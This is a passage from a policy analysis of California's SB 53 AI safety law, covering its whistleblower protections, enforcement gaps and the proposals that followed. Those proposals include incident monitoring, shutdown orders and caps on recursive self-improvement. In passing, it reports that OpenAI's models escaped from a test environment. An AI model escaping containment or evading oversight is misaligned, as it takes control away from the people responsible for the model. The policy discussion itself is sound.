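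A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI, this could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The institute also explains that other employees have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law already covers reports of legal violations to any government agency. Protection therefore depends on both who speaks and what they disclose:

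| Person | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Protected under the general law | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 would thus protect an engineer outside the safety team who told the Attorney General that the company had ignored its framework, but not one who warned that the company was fully following a dangerously weak framework. The institute thinks some full-time contractors on long contracts might persuade a court that they count as employees.

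An employee who sues over retaliation has a fairly strong position. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are ambiguous and predicts more litigation over what employees can recover. The Institute for Law & AI expects that existing remedies in California's Labor Code, including damages, will apply. It is more worried about the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaking a framework.

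Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it must get monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the disclosures and responses every quarter, though one who is accused need not see the accusation. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who sincerely reported a danger on weak evidence could therefore be unprotected if the company identified them.

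SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them every year. Developers don't have to tell the public, so the lack of a public whistleblowing policy is not evidence of a violation. Public policies are also weak evidence that the law changed anything, because they may predate it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, provided for anonymous reporting months before Newsom signed SB 53.

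### The late amendments

The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrow definition of a covered employee to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported those drafts, regretted the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended it as a compromise. He said AI companies had worried about their trade secrets and about people using the protections unfairly.

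That concern would be a good reason not to protect leaks to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, since the law only protects disclosures to government authorities and people inside the company. Contractors often do the safety testing, and the report Newsom commissioned recommended protecting them.

The statute protects employees before harm occurs as well as after. The Public Press's second criticism is that they are protected only after harm, unless they predict a catastrophe, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury. But that definition only helps determine which employees are covered. The section on what they may disclose refers to danger from a catastrophic risk and to violations of the law, neither of which requires anyone to have been hurt. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether protection applied before harm, he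 correctly answered "before or after".

A better criticism is that the law sets the required danger too high. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk to 49 lives would apparently not be enough to protect an employee who reports it, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Employees can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure might kill, and those who are unsure may stay silent.

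The law may also fail to stop AI companies from using equity to pressure staff into silence. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, but the San Francisco Public Press points out that the law has no rule against companies taking back equity.

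### Whether anyone verifies compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group also objected that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would not have to reduce it unless its own framework said so.

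Events in 2026 largely supported the point about verification. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a watchdog that had read OpenAI's system card, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The best reply comes from the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues. They write that regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Under the "trust but verify" approach, companies disclose the evidence and public bodies check it. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge the law as California's final answer.

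This is a good argument for the parts of SB 53 that produce public documents. Outsiders have used frameworks and system cards to find gaps, compare companies and accuse one of breaking its promises. The argument is weaker for the confidential reports. If the July attack fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident, SB 53 did not require a report on one of the most informative events of the year, and legislators learned about it from company statements and the press. The Office of Emergency Services can read what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or demand a company's records. The Attorney General used a subpoena to investigate OpenAI, but only after the attack had become public.

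Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the system for evaluating models. In their view, the state also still has to decide how to sort incident reports. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need that kind of expertise. Others have moved to Anthropic or, from the report's advisory group, to OpenAI.

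### Proposals since August 2026

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to watch for serious incidents, such as a model hacking into other computers or reaching confidential data, while they train and test new models. OpenAI also wanted stricter security rules at every stage of development. Such a monitoring rule would have applied to the test from which OpenAI's models escaped.

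Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state requirements a year earlier. The risk would be smaller if California applied the new duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because start-ups would then pay nothing until they grew that large. Kimura thought the rules might both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary.

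Newsom then signed two bills on outside checks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. Developers don't have to use them, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to volunteer. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither bill restores the compulsory audits that legislators had removed from SB 53.

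On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to speed up work on both laws and convened experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety rules by November. The state released the recommendations on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It proposes that:

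- the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers;
- independent bodies should test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment;
- developers should report more kinds of safety incident;
- developers should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

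These proposals would supply most of what Americans for Responsible Innovation had found missing, including standards, verification and a way to respond to emergencies. They would also drop SB 53's central approach, which is to let each developer write its own rules and then hold it to them. "All AI developers" could include thousands of companies that have never trained a model with close to 10^26 operations, so the cost to small firms that Kimura described would become a much more serious objection.

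The recommendations would not change any developer's duties unless the Legislature turned them into law. In December, the Legislature already had one related bill to consider, the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies.
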